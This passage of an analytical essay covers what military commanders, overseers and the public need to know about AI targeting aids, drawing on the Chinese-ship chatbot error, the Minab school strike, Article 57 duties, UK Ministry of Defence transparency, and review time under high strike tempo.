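
The software and the reviewers perform equally well in both locations. But a commander who learned at the first location that "confirmed" nominations are nearly always right would be badly wrong to expect the same at the second.

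The true figures will probably be worse, because reviewers tend to misidentify the same vehicles as the detector. A person will often mistake a pipe lorry for a launcher when the software does. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of easy false nominations, such as buses, but only 30% of pipe lorries. If two-thirds of the false nominations in their trial were easy and the rest were pipe lorries, they would have caught 70% overall (⅔ × 90% + ⅓ × 30%). In an oilfield, where three-quarters of the false nominations are pipe lorries, they would catch only 45% (¼ × 90% + ¾ × 30%), so 44 of the 80 false nominations would pass instead of 24.

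A second reviewer helps less than a commander might expect. If two reviewers each missed 30% of false nominations and their mistakes were unrelated, only 9% would get past both, or about seven of the 80. In the oilfield, 1% of the easy mistakes and 49% of the pipe lorries would get past both, or about 30 in total. Even that result assumes that neither reviewer sees the other's answer and that the detector's nomination doesn't sway them. New evidence, such as a view from another angle or a different sensor, usually helps more than another person looking at the same picture.

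### The Chinese ship

A commander can't ask how well someone checked an AI's output without knowing that AI produced it. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated across the US military about a Chinese ship in the Middle East. It described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a story for CNN. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* retells CNN's account in enough detail to follow the mistake from one desk to the next:

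1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest.
2. An analyst at Special Operations Command put this intelligence into a chatbot.
3. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other signals, and misidentified the cargo.
4. The analyst used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out.
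5. Military officials began preparing to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air.
6. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had the cargo wrong, and they called off the boarding.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, one of whom thought the report had "almost started a war". It couldn't establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is also unclear what checks anyone made before the report went out.

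The report was "formatted like any other", according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, and officials discovered the chatbot's part only when they re-examined the report. If it included a notice about AI, that notice had not reached the people preparing to board. The standard format probably made things worse. Readers could once take it as a sign that a trained person had worked through the evidence, but a chatbot can now produce it in seconds.

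The mixture of sources could mislead in a similar way. A commander who saw that a conclusion drew on both public records and intercepted signals might reasonably think that two independent kinds of evidence agreed, when in this case the chatbot had combined the two and drawn the conclusion itself.

Knowing how language models work wouldn't have helped a commander who had no idea that one was involved. Asking who had identified the cargo, and from what information, would have been much more useful. Someone looked into this only after the aircraft had taken off.

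Sources told CNN that similar errors had happened before. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that different parts of the US government use different AI tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. A commander who receives reports from several organisations therefore can't assume that they all checked their work in the same way.

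### Labels on AI-made products

The UK Ministry of Defence addresses this problem in JSP 936, which requires that documents, images and other products "clearly state that AI has been used in their production". If a British analyst had written the report on the ship, its readers should have seen such a statement.

The analyst might have thought the rule didn't apply, because the directive excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, if the resulting material carries little risk. A report that could send armed troops onto a foreign ship is not low-risk, but someone who uses the same chatbot for emails and intelligence may not make that distinction. Even when the exclusion applies, users are still responsible for checking the output.

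Even an accurate label can give the commander very little information. The American analyst used AI twice, once to interpret the cargo data and once to lay out the report. Only the first use was dangerous in itself, but "AI has been used" describes both. If most analysts use AI to tidy their formatting, most reports will carry the label and readers will stop noticing it. This may happen soon, since TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months.

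When a product carries high risk, the ministry also recommends making information about how people developed, used and assured the AI available to whoever owns the risk of decisions based on the product. Of the two, only the bare label is compulsory. For the ship, a useful label would have read, "A chatbot identified the cargo. Nobody has checked this against the manifest."

### Passing uncertainty up

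The Alan Turing Institute's *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, examined, among other questions, how much of this detail should reach senior decision-makers. It found that technical knowledge of AI varied greatly among national security decision-makers. They were generally more confident in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to work out their causes. They were also readier to trust conclusions from AI when other intelligence, which people could interpret without AI, supported those conclusions.

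The study recommended presenting the information in layers. A non-specialist should always be able to understand the main assessment, with details of the system's performance and limits available on request. Decision-makers would also get short, optional briefings from experts before important meetings. The organisation that produces an assessment would remain responsible for evaluating the AI's error rates.

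This is sensible as long as any fact that could reverse the decision is in the main assessment, not in a technical annex. The ship's readers would have had no reason to request the annex, because they didn't know there was anything technical to ask about.

The researchers also wanted guidance on when an assessment should mention AI, and they envisaged a threshold below which analysts could leave it out. The ministry's rule has no such threshold for the products it covers. A threshold would mean fewer pointless labels, but analysts would have to judge correctly which uses mattered, and the analyst in the ship case may have seen nothing worth mentioning. The safer compromise is to label every product and make the label specific.

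British intelligence already has a "probability yardstick", in which *highly likely* means roughly 80% to 90% and *unlikely* means roughly 25% to 35%. Going by precision alone, an average nomination is therefore highly likely to be a launcher in an area where one vehicle in ten is a launcher, but unlikely to be one in an area where only one in 100 is. If the detector gave a lorry in each area the same score, 0.83, an analyst would still have to describe them to the commander in opposite terms.

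Words for probability, such as "likely", should come with a number. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) asked members of the public in 24 countries to interpret such phrases from climate change reports. People generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the scientists intended, and their readings were more accurate when the numerical range appeared next to the phrase. Commanders have more practice with this language than the public, but adding a number takes little effort.

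Some uncertainty can't be expressed on the yardstick. For example, nobody can give a percentage for a detection in woodland if the detector hasn't been tested there. The ministry requires risk owners who face considerable uncertainty, such as in a fast-changing environment, to understand it and tell everyone involved in operating the system about it. A message to the commander might read: "Unlikely to be a launcher on the detector's evidence alone (about one in three). Image two hours old. No second source. Detector untested near trees."

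### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two US Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. Most public information about the investigation comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose reporting the newspaper carried.

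The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the US military still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by about 2017 the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

At least one American analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no link to the official database for developing targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in later years without updating the database, according to people familiar with the investigation, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

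The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entries, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. It also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, the image may have been recent enough to show the pitch and the walls, while the label "Revolutionary Guard facility" was older. Asking for the image's date wouldn't have revealed this, so a commander also needs to know when someone last confirmed that the label was still correct.

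The part AI played is much less clear. Staff entered the site, with its old classification, into the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines more than 150 sources of data and helps plan strikes. The site was then among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence.

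Nobody has explained why they expected this. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract provides.

Published reporting doesn't establish that AI independently decided to attack the school, as The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* stresses. Former military leaders in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* say that the military would have selected a fixed site like this in advance, and that its AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. The same mistake could have happened with paper files. But if the officials'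 account is right, the software still mattered, because staff who believed it was checking for outdated intelligence had less reason to check themselves.

The people who approved the target may also have had fewer independent checks than they thought. If Maven, the planners and the reviewers all started from the same classification, their agreement was little extra evidence that it was correct. Target vetting, an optional procedure in US doctrine, checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official thought skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone did it for Minab. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Their review was routine but not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether it would have caught the mistake.

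Palantir has since enabled Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that this check has caught some anomalies. Commanders now have some reason to expect what Central Command staff expected in February. They still need to know how many errors the check misses and whether it can read remarks in databases not linked to the main one.

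### What the law expects a commander to find out

In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not taken every practicable step to check its target before hitting the Minab school, the Los Angeles Times reported. The mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. A White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council's work and said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

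The duty to verify appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United Kingdom has ratified. The United States has not, but it accepts a legal duty to take feasible precautions in attack. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians;
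- refrain from an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage;
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target isn't military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

These duties fit the commander's two later decisions fairly well. The duty to choose methods includes setting limits for the detector, and the duties to verify and cancel apply to individual targets. For acceptance into service, Article 36 of the same treaty requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. It is debatable whether this covers software that only nominates targets, but a state that intends to fire missiles at those targets would be wise to review the software anyway.

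When it ratified the treaty, the United Kingdom stated that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones, and that commanders have to decide based on the information reasonably available to them. A commander with two days to approve a fixed target can therefore be expected to find out much more than one with two minutes before a launcher fires. But the commander with two minutes had weeks beforehand to learn the detector's error rates, so lack of time excuses only ignorance of facts about the particular target.

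Whether harm was foreseeable depends partly on what the commander could have known. In its 2003 judgment on General Stanislav Galić, who commanded Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. By that standard, a test report probably counts against a commander who had it and never opened it.

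If a detector makes 500 nominations at 84% precision, a commander can foresee that about 24 false ones will pass the human check, but not which ones. The law sets no acceptable error rate and doesn't demand certainty, but the duty to verify applies to each attack, so a good average doesn't excuse skipping a feasible check on a particular lorry. A reasonable commander should at least find out whether the detector has been shown to work in these conditions, how often its confirmed nominations are wrong, how old the supporting intelligence is, and whether any of that intelligence is independent of the detector.

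### Whether ignorance can excuse

If the commander knew none of this and the missile hit a pipe lorry and killed its driver, there is a serious argument that ignorance should excuse the commander, at least from criminal punishment.

Criminal law mostly punishes people for what they intended or knew. Under the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it means the person lacked the state of mind the crime requires. Someone who sincerely believes that a lorry is a launcher doesn't intend to attack a civilian. In 1948, an American tribunal at Nuremberg took a similar approach to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway because he expected a Soviet advance that never came. It acquitted him of that charge because he could honestly have thought the destruction necessary on the facts as they appeared to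 him.

The closest precedent for Minab also favours the commander. In 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. US intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such mistakes listed the embassy at an old address. A committee advising the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor thought the aircrew bore no responsibility for being given the wrong target, and that it was inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible because another agency had given them wrong information.

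Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, extended the argument to weapons that choose their own targets. If nobody can predict what such a weapon will do, Sparrow argued, it is unfair to blame the officer who sent it. Sparrow concluded that the weapons should not be used at all, because fighting a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. An army therefore can't cite this argument to excuse its officers while still using the weapons.

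The argument against excusing the commander starts from the duty to verify. If the law requires someone to find out a fact, not knowing it may be an offence instead of an excuse. A commander who sends the detector into woodland, realising that nobody has tested it there, isn't ignorant in the relevant sense, because they are knowingly taking a risk of unknown size.

Lawyers disagree about how far criminal law reaches such a commander. The Red Cross's commentary on Additional Protocol I counts reckless attacks on civilians as "wilful", but not merely careless ones, and the judges in the Galić case agreed. Many lawyers think the Rome Statute generally requires more than recklessness. It does hold commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their command that they "should have known" about, but a detector can't commit a crime, so this rule doesn't easily extend to its mistakes.

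A state can still be responsible when no individual is guilty. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything its armed forces do and may have to pay compensation for violations. The United States paid for the deaths and damage in Belgrade, although it maintained that the bombing was an accident. Armed forces can also discipline or dismiss an officer for carelessness that falls well short of a war crime.

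How far ignorance excuses a commander should depend on what the commander didn't know. Commanders can be excused for not knowing why the detector gave a particular lorry a score of 0.83, because its developers may not know either and commanders can manage without the explanation. If the model card included a warning that the detector confuses pipe lorries with launchers, it is hard to excuse a commander for not knowing that. If the testers knew and left the warning off the card, most of the blame belongs to them and to whoever accepted the detector into service without asking.

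## The public, legislators and affected civilians: what they can be told

People who will never see the launcher detector's screen also make decisions about the system. Voters decide whether to accept its use and whom to hold responsible when a strike goes wrong. People who live or drive in the area it searches have to work out how to stay safe and, if a strike injures them, how to get compensation. Almost none of these decisions require technical knowledge, but governments withhold much of the information they do require.

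### What the public decides

Voters deciding whether to accept the detector need to know what the army uses it for, since helping to choose targets is very different from counting lorries at a border. They also need to know who makes the final decision, what checks come before a strike, and how many mistakes get past those checks. They can use the number of mistakes without understanding neural networks. If the army announced only that the detector finds 95% of launchers and that a person checks every nomination, most voters would probably imagine very few mistakes. They might reconsider on learning that, where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, about 41 of every 100 vehicles that pass the human check are not launchers.

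Consent also depends on the alternative. A voter who dislikes military AI might still prefer the detector if analysts working without it make even more mistakes. Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes told a House of Lords committee that the UK Ministry of Defence compares AI systems in development with older methods, such as ten analysts studying the same images (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

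To hold someone to account, people need to know what happened, who approved it and what rules that person was supposed to follow. After the strike on the school in Minab, the important questions were who should have corrected the target database and why an analyst's remark about the building never reached commanders. Knowing how the Maven software ranks targets would not have helped people answer either question.

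For people near a weapon, the simplest useful information is a warning. Paul Lincoln, then the ministry's second most senior official, gave the committee the example of anti-tank mines, around which British forces would put up signs. People don't need to know how the fuse works to follow the signs. A detector that searches from the air is harder to signpost, because a public map of its search area would also help the launcher crews. Still, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit it. A warning that doesn't mention AI, such as "Keep off the valley road at night", would be one example.

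Telling drivers that the detector confuses pipe lorries with launchers would be more specific, but it wouldn't help them much, and the army would still have to be responsible for preventing the mistake. People who deliver pipes for a living can't easily stop, and an enemy could use the same information to disguise launchers as pipe lorries.

After a strike, an injured driver or a bereaved family needs to be told, in a language they can read, which country fired, where to send a claim and what evidence to include. The families in Minab still have no official confirmation of who fired. Even with this information, claimants may have no right to payment. The US Foreign Claims Act, for instance, excludes combat damage, so any payment is at the government's discretion.

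### What people know about military AI

The Institute for Global Affairs, a research organisation, and the polling company YouGov found in September 2026 that only 8% of Americans had heard "a lot" about their military's use of AI in the war with Iran, according to Mother Jones' *Killer AI is already here* (2026). The article's other figures for this question add up to more than 100%, so they are best ignored.

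Public arguments about military AI don't seem to reach many people either. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, were in dispute over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models. ITIF's *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026) reports a poll of 1,976 US adults on 25 February, in which 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute and only 12% had heard a lot.

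In a Quinnipiac University phone survey of 1,397 US adults in mid-March, a slight majority opposed the military using AI to select targets, while 36% supported it (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*). But "select" could mean flagging vehicles for an analyst to check, or choosing a target and firing without anyone's approval. Someone could reasonably accept the first and reject the second, so the result is a poor guide to what the public thinks of the launcher detector.

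An old survey illustrates how much public support for military AI can depend on what people are told just before they answer. In August 2018, researchers at the Brookings Institution asked 2,000 American internet users whether AI should be developed for warfare. *Brookings survey finds divided views on artificial intelligence for warfare* (West, 2018) reports that 30% said yes, 39% said no and the rest were unsure. When the question supposed that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45% said yes and 25% said no.

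The Brookings survey also gives some indication of what people want. Majorities thought companies should have AI review boards (67%), a mediation process for harm (66%) and audit trails that record how designers made their decisions (62%). Each of these lets someone check the work or put things right. But the questions were about companies rather than armies, and it is easy to support a safeguard when the question doesn't mention its drawbacks.

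Two polls from 2026 are consistent with this, although neither was about military AI. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* reports that about eight in ten US adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In a survey of 1,000 voting-age Americans on 24–27 April, 61% thought the president should need Congress's approval to launch military action abroad, according to the Institute for Global Affairs' *The New View on American Defense*.

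All these polls recorded opinions that people already had. To learn what people would want to know before deciding, researchers could describe a system such as the launcher detector to a few dozen citizens, let them question officers and critics over a weekend, and write down every question. Those questions would be a better basis for deciding what to publish than an official's guess.

### What to release and what to keep secret

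In 2022 the UK Ministry of Defence rejected absolute transparency but accepted that public consent depends on a "shared understanding" suited to the context. It promised to be open about a system's purpose, the limits on its use and its safeguards, but not about test results and incidents, which are the best evidence of whether the safeguards work.

Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper for a Canadian think tank, distinguishes internal transparency, which lets a military's own staff understand a system, from external transparency towards everyone else. Militaries are much more willing to commit to internal transparency. But Marijan notes that some states have revealed even roughly how many nuclear warheads they have, because the information helps other states trust them. The same approach could work for AI if governments considered each kind of information separately.

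The case for release is strongest for a system's **purpose**, because people cannot consent to a use they have never heard of. But an enemy who learns that an army can find launchers from the air may hide them better or build decoys, so an army could reasonably keep a new detector secret until its first use. After that, the enemy will probably assume the detector exists, and would learn little from a description such as "software that helps to find military vehicles in aerial images".

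**Limits on use** that govern people's decisions, such as "we strike nothing on the detector's evidence alone", should be public so that voters can hold the army to them. Limits on the conditions of use, such as "we don't use the detector in woodland", should go only to people with secret access, because enemy launcher crews could use them to decide where to hide.

Publishing safeguards lets people judge whether they seem adequate and complain when an army ignores them, but it can also help an enemy exploit them. In an area with 1,000 vehicles, the detector normally flags about 29. If an enemy knew that the commander must suspend the search when the detector flags more than 6% of vehicles, it could stop the search with about 33 convincing decoys. The army can safely publish that a named officer must suspend the search when the detector behaves unexpectedly, as long as it keeps the 6% threshold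 secret.

**Test results** are harder. Without them the public has only the army's word that the detector works. However, Marijan warns that too much openness about how a system functions can show attackers how to interfere with it or corrupt its data, and a line such as "misses launchers partly hidden by buildings" is practically a set of instructions. Overall figures are safer, though they can also reveal more than they seem to. If an enemy knew the detector's two error rates and learned that 84% of its nominations in one valley were correct, it could work backwards:

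- The odds that a nomination is correct are 84 to 16, or 5.25 to 1.
- The detector is 47.5 times as likely to flag a launcher as another vehicle.
- 5.25 ÷ 47.5 is about 0.11, or one launcher for every nine other vehicles.

The enemy would then know that the army thought one vehicle in ten there was a launcher. If the true share were two in ten, the enemy would also know that the army had badly underestimated its forces. But a figure from a trial with a published mix of vehicles reveals nothing about a real valley.

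At the September 2023 hearing, Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, asked when the ministry would resume publishing the outcomes of its Article 36 legal reviews of weapons. He said publication had given people confidence in British weapons. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, answered only that publication was subject to national security. The ministry could at least publish whether each weapon had passed, without giving the reasons.

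A full account of an **incident** may show an enemy how to make the system fail again. Staff may also hide mistakes if they expect to read about them in a newspaper. Partly for this reason, the accident investigators in the ministry's Defence Safety Authority don't assign blame. But secrecy often doesn't last. The public learned about the false report on the Chinese ship, and most of what it knows about the Minab investigation, from anonymous officials who chose what to reveal. An army would do better to announce promptly what happened, who was hurt and what it is changing, and to withhold the technical cause until it has fixed the fault.

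### The senior officers' report of 2025

The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) is a real attempt to inform the public about military AI. It summarises statements from Responsible AI Senior Officers, who make sure their organisations follow the ministry's AI policy. Each officer submits a yearly statement backed by auditable evidence. The officers don't build, test or certify AI, and they don't decide when to deploy it.

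| Question a citizen might ask | What the ministry discloses |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible for following the policy? | A senior officer in each of 17 organisations, including the Army, Navy and Air Force |
| How far have they got? | A "formative stage"; over half of the organisations have introduced AI ethics guidance and training |
| What is the biggest difficulty? | Too few qualified staff, according to every officer |
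| What else is going wrong? | Inconsistent contract terms, suppliers of uneven ability, and policy that teams still have to turn into practical guidance |
| Who approves the riskiest uses? | Possibly ministers, where a use is novel, high-risk or contentious |
| Which weapons or targeting systems use AI? | None named |
| How many uses are high-risk, and has anyone refused one? | No figures |
| How well do the systems work? | No test results |
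| Has anything gone wrong? | No incidents described, and no statement that there were none |
| How might AI affect civilians? | Outside the report's scope |

The ministry is fairly candid about its difficulties, and a legislator could use the admissions about staff and contracts to press for more money or better terms. Readers have to take the reassuring parts on trust. For example, the ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but doesn't reproduce the officers' statements or give figures for either. It also promises at the end to act on "the report's recommendations", but never lists any.

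The note on AI use at the end of the report is better than most such disclosures. It explains that humans wrote the report, used AI tools for spell checks and summarising, and reviewed the output, which is far more informative than the label "AI has been used".

People who followed Parliament could already have learned more about actual uses. At the 2023 hearing, Cartlidge named Spotter, an image-recognition project, and described work to improve a robot that goes into areas with chemical or radiological hazards. Copinger-Symes said British forces had used commercial AI tools during the evacuation from Sudan to find gatherings of civilians and safe places to move people to. In April 2024 a minister told the House of Lords that the ministry had some 250 AI projects under way or about to start (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024).

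The ministry could add much of the missing information without naming any system. Suppose it had reported 250 projects, of which it rated 12 critical, refused two and withdrew one after an incident. These figures are invented, but real ones would give voters some idea of whether the ministry ever stops a project, without helping an enemy hide a launcher.

### Understanding on the public's behalf

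When information has to stay secret, someone with access can examine it on the public's behalf. A legislator might read the detector's full test results in a closed room and then announce whether they justify using it near towns. Voters would then be relying on the legislator's judgement of the detector instead of their own, so they would need to know what the legislator saw, whether the legislator had expert help, and whether anyone could have kept an unfavourable verdict from being published.

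The House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems wrote in its summary, *Aspiration vs reality* (UK Parliament, 2023), that democratic endorsement would require better public understanding of AI weapons, a larger role for Parliament and continued public confidence. It found that the government had fallen short of its stated ambitions. *Proceed with caution* (2023), by the campaign group Drone Wars, quotes the committee as finding "no sign of a move towards democratisation of this debate".

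The committee's public hearings brought out useful facts but left some gaps. Lord Browne asked whether a "black-box" system, one that even its builders don't understand, could pass a weapons review. Lincoln replied that people need to understand how a system operates and that it must be demonstrably reliable, but didn't say whether a black-box system could pass. When a bishop on the committee asked how long a review takes, the witnesses didn't have an average. It is normal at such hearings for an officer to promise to write back later, but these were basic questions about the main legal check on new weapons.

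Lord Clement-Jones asked how the ministry knew what the public would accept. Cartlidge answered that elections decide such matters, but he didn't know what the opinion polls showed. The committee's chair objected that an election result doesn't authorise every policy that follows it. The chair was right, since an election can hardly show that voters consent to a use of AI most of them have never heard of.

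The ministry's reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), accepted some of the committee's requests and politely declined others:

- **Spending.** The committee wanted yearly figures for spending on AI in defence. The ministry answered that AI is usually one part of a larger system, and that separating its cost would be like pricing the AI in a smartphone. It said it was looking for ways to give a better picture.
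- **Parliament.** The committee wanted enough information to scrutinise policy, and warned that the government must not use secrecy to avoid accountability. The ministry promised to share "suitable information" about classified programmes through "appropriate mechanisms", and pointed to the closed briefings it had given the committee.
- **The public.** The committee wanted the government to engage with the public on AI weapons. The ministry replied that defence doesn't usually consult or poll the public at large. It relies on experts, events and outside research, such as a government survey of attitudes to data and AI in general.
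- **Outside advice.** The committee wanted the ministry to publish the membership and minutes of its AI Ethics Advisory Panel. The ministry agreed.

The smartphone comparison is a fair defence of the missing spending figures, but it doesn't explain why the ministry can't count its high-risk uses. Its directive now requires teams to rate the risk of each use, so somebody should have that count.

The exchange also shows how little power this kind of oversight can have. The ministry chose what went into the closed briefings and didn't have to accept the committee's recommendations. The committee was set up for a single inquiry, which has ended, so it can't check what the ministry did next. Other committees can take up the subject, and a House of Commons report has since covered AI expertise in defence, but their members have to learn the subject from scratch.

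The permanent bodies are mostly part of the ministry. The ethics panel includes outside critics, but it can only advise. When the ministry replied to the Lords, the panel's chair was the official responsible for the ministry's AI strategy. In 2022 the ministry acknowledged that the panel had played no part in its policy on lethal autonomous weapons. The Defence Safety Authority, by contrast, sets and enforces safety rules, and its accident investigators may examine accidents involving AI. They don't assign blame, which helps them find causes but leaves the public without a finding on who was responsible.

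Courts are independent of the ministry and can assign blame, but they act only when someone brings a case. A driver's family would first have to learn whose missile it was. Since 2013, British judges in civil cases have been able to consider secret evidence that the claimant never sees. A security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the claimant's interests in the closed hearing but, after reading the evidence, normally can't discuss it with the claimant. If the secret file wrongly recorded that the lorry had left a military base that morning, the advocate couldn't check this with the family, who might know it was false.

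Overseers can make up for some of this by being open about the limits of their access. A committee that has to keep the detector's test results secret can still publish what it asked for and which requests the ministry refused. A voter who knows nothing about AI could understand "We asked how often confirmed nominations are wrong, and the ministry would not tell us", though that statement would not help a launcher crew.

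## When time, staff or secrecy rule out the required depth

An army can work out what its analysts and commanders need to know and still be unable to give it to them. The detector may make more nominations than anyone can check properly, the army may have too few trained people, or a supplier or intelligence agency may refuse to share a fact. Planners can foresee most of these shortages. They should work out how much checking an operation needs, as they would with fuel, and change the operation if they can't provide that much.

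### How long a check takes

Four analysts working an eight-hour shift without a break have 4 × 8 × 3,600 = 115,200 seconds between them. If the launcher detector makes 500 nominations during the shift, they can spend about 230 seconds on each. If it makes 5,000, they can spend about 23. The times in this table are invented, and a real team should measure its own.

| Check | Seconds | Running total |
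|---|---|---|
| Look at the plain image and judge what the vehicle is | 10 | 10 |
| Compare it with known lookalikes, such as pipe lorries | 10 | 20 |
| Compare the weather and terrain with the tested conditions | 15 | 35 |
| Find the age of the image and of any supporting intelligence | 20 | 55 |
| Look at earlier images of the same spot | 60 | 115 |
| Look for another source, such as radar | 90 | 205 |
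| Record the decision and the reason for it | 15 | 220 |

An analyst can do all of this in 230 seconds, but 23 seconds is only enough to look at the picture and consider whether it shows pipe lorries. The short check leaves out nearly all the evidence that the detector didn't have, so it is mostly a second opinion on the same image.

Mistakes can grow faster than the workload when reviewers hurry. Where one vehicle in 100 is a launcher, reviewers who catch 70% of false nominations let about 101 through in a batch of 500. If hurrying cut their catch rate to 40%, about 2,030 would get through in a batch of 5,000, which is twenty times as many false targets from ten times as many nominations. Doing every check on all 5,000 would take 39 analysts instead of four.

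### The tempo in Iran

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. The published figures for its pace come from several sources:

- **First 24 hours:** more than 1,000 targets, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, an analysis by a Washington think tank. The Israeli Air Force struck over 750 more.
- **An unspecified 96 hours:** 2,000 targets, according to a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, which Gungor (2026), in *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war*, quotes.
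- **First 13 days:** about 6,000 targets, according to the Pentagon's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026).
- **First 29 days:** more than 11,000, according to the Pentagon's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026).
- **First 38 days:** 13,000, a figure Stanley gave at a conference that Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, covered.

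That is about 340 targets a day over the 38 days. The 2025 American campaign against the Houthis in Yemen averaged a little under 20 a day, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm.

It is unclear how much of this pace was due to AI. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report that the Maven system, with Anthropic's Claude model built in, suggested and ranked hundreds of targets during planning. Stanley credited xAI's Grok model in his sworn statement, but he was defending xAI's training data centre against an environmental lawsuit, so he had a reason to stress Grok's importance. CSIS reports that American forces worked from a long-standing target list on the first day, so people could have examined many of those targets months earlier.

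A calculation in the defence magazine War on the Rocks gives roughly 86 seconds per decision for a thousand strikes in 24 hours. This assumes that one team made every decision in turn and began its reviews only when the 24 hours began. Ten teams working in parallel would have had over 14 minutes for each decision. There don't seem to be any public figures for how long reviewers spent on each target or how many targets they rejected, which would be much more useful than the number of strikes.

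The pace of targeting may also rise. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, cite a book on Maven that gives a figure of up to 5,000 targets in a single day.

### A strategy that puts speed first

Seven weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the Pentagon's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). Hegseth told senior leaders that "speed wins" and that they must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Among other things, he ordered the department to:

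- be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release;
- set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that aren't in statute;
- treat testing and certification rules that hold up fielding as "blockers" to eliminate;
- report every month on how quickly the main projects deploy.

Hegseth also asked for measures of how much people use AI and how it affects their missions, but not whether they understand it. The department's 2020 principle that personnel should have an appropriate understanding of AI began as a policy memorandum. The board could therefore presumably waive requirements that rest on that principle alone, but it can't waive the law of war.

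The 30-day rule is hard to reconcile with teaching people which situations cause a system to fail, because each new version can fail in different ones. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the removal of many old barriers, but they think rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose. If nobody has found out where a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and work around it.

### The case for speed

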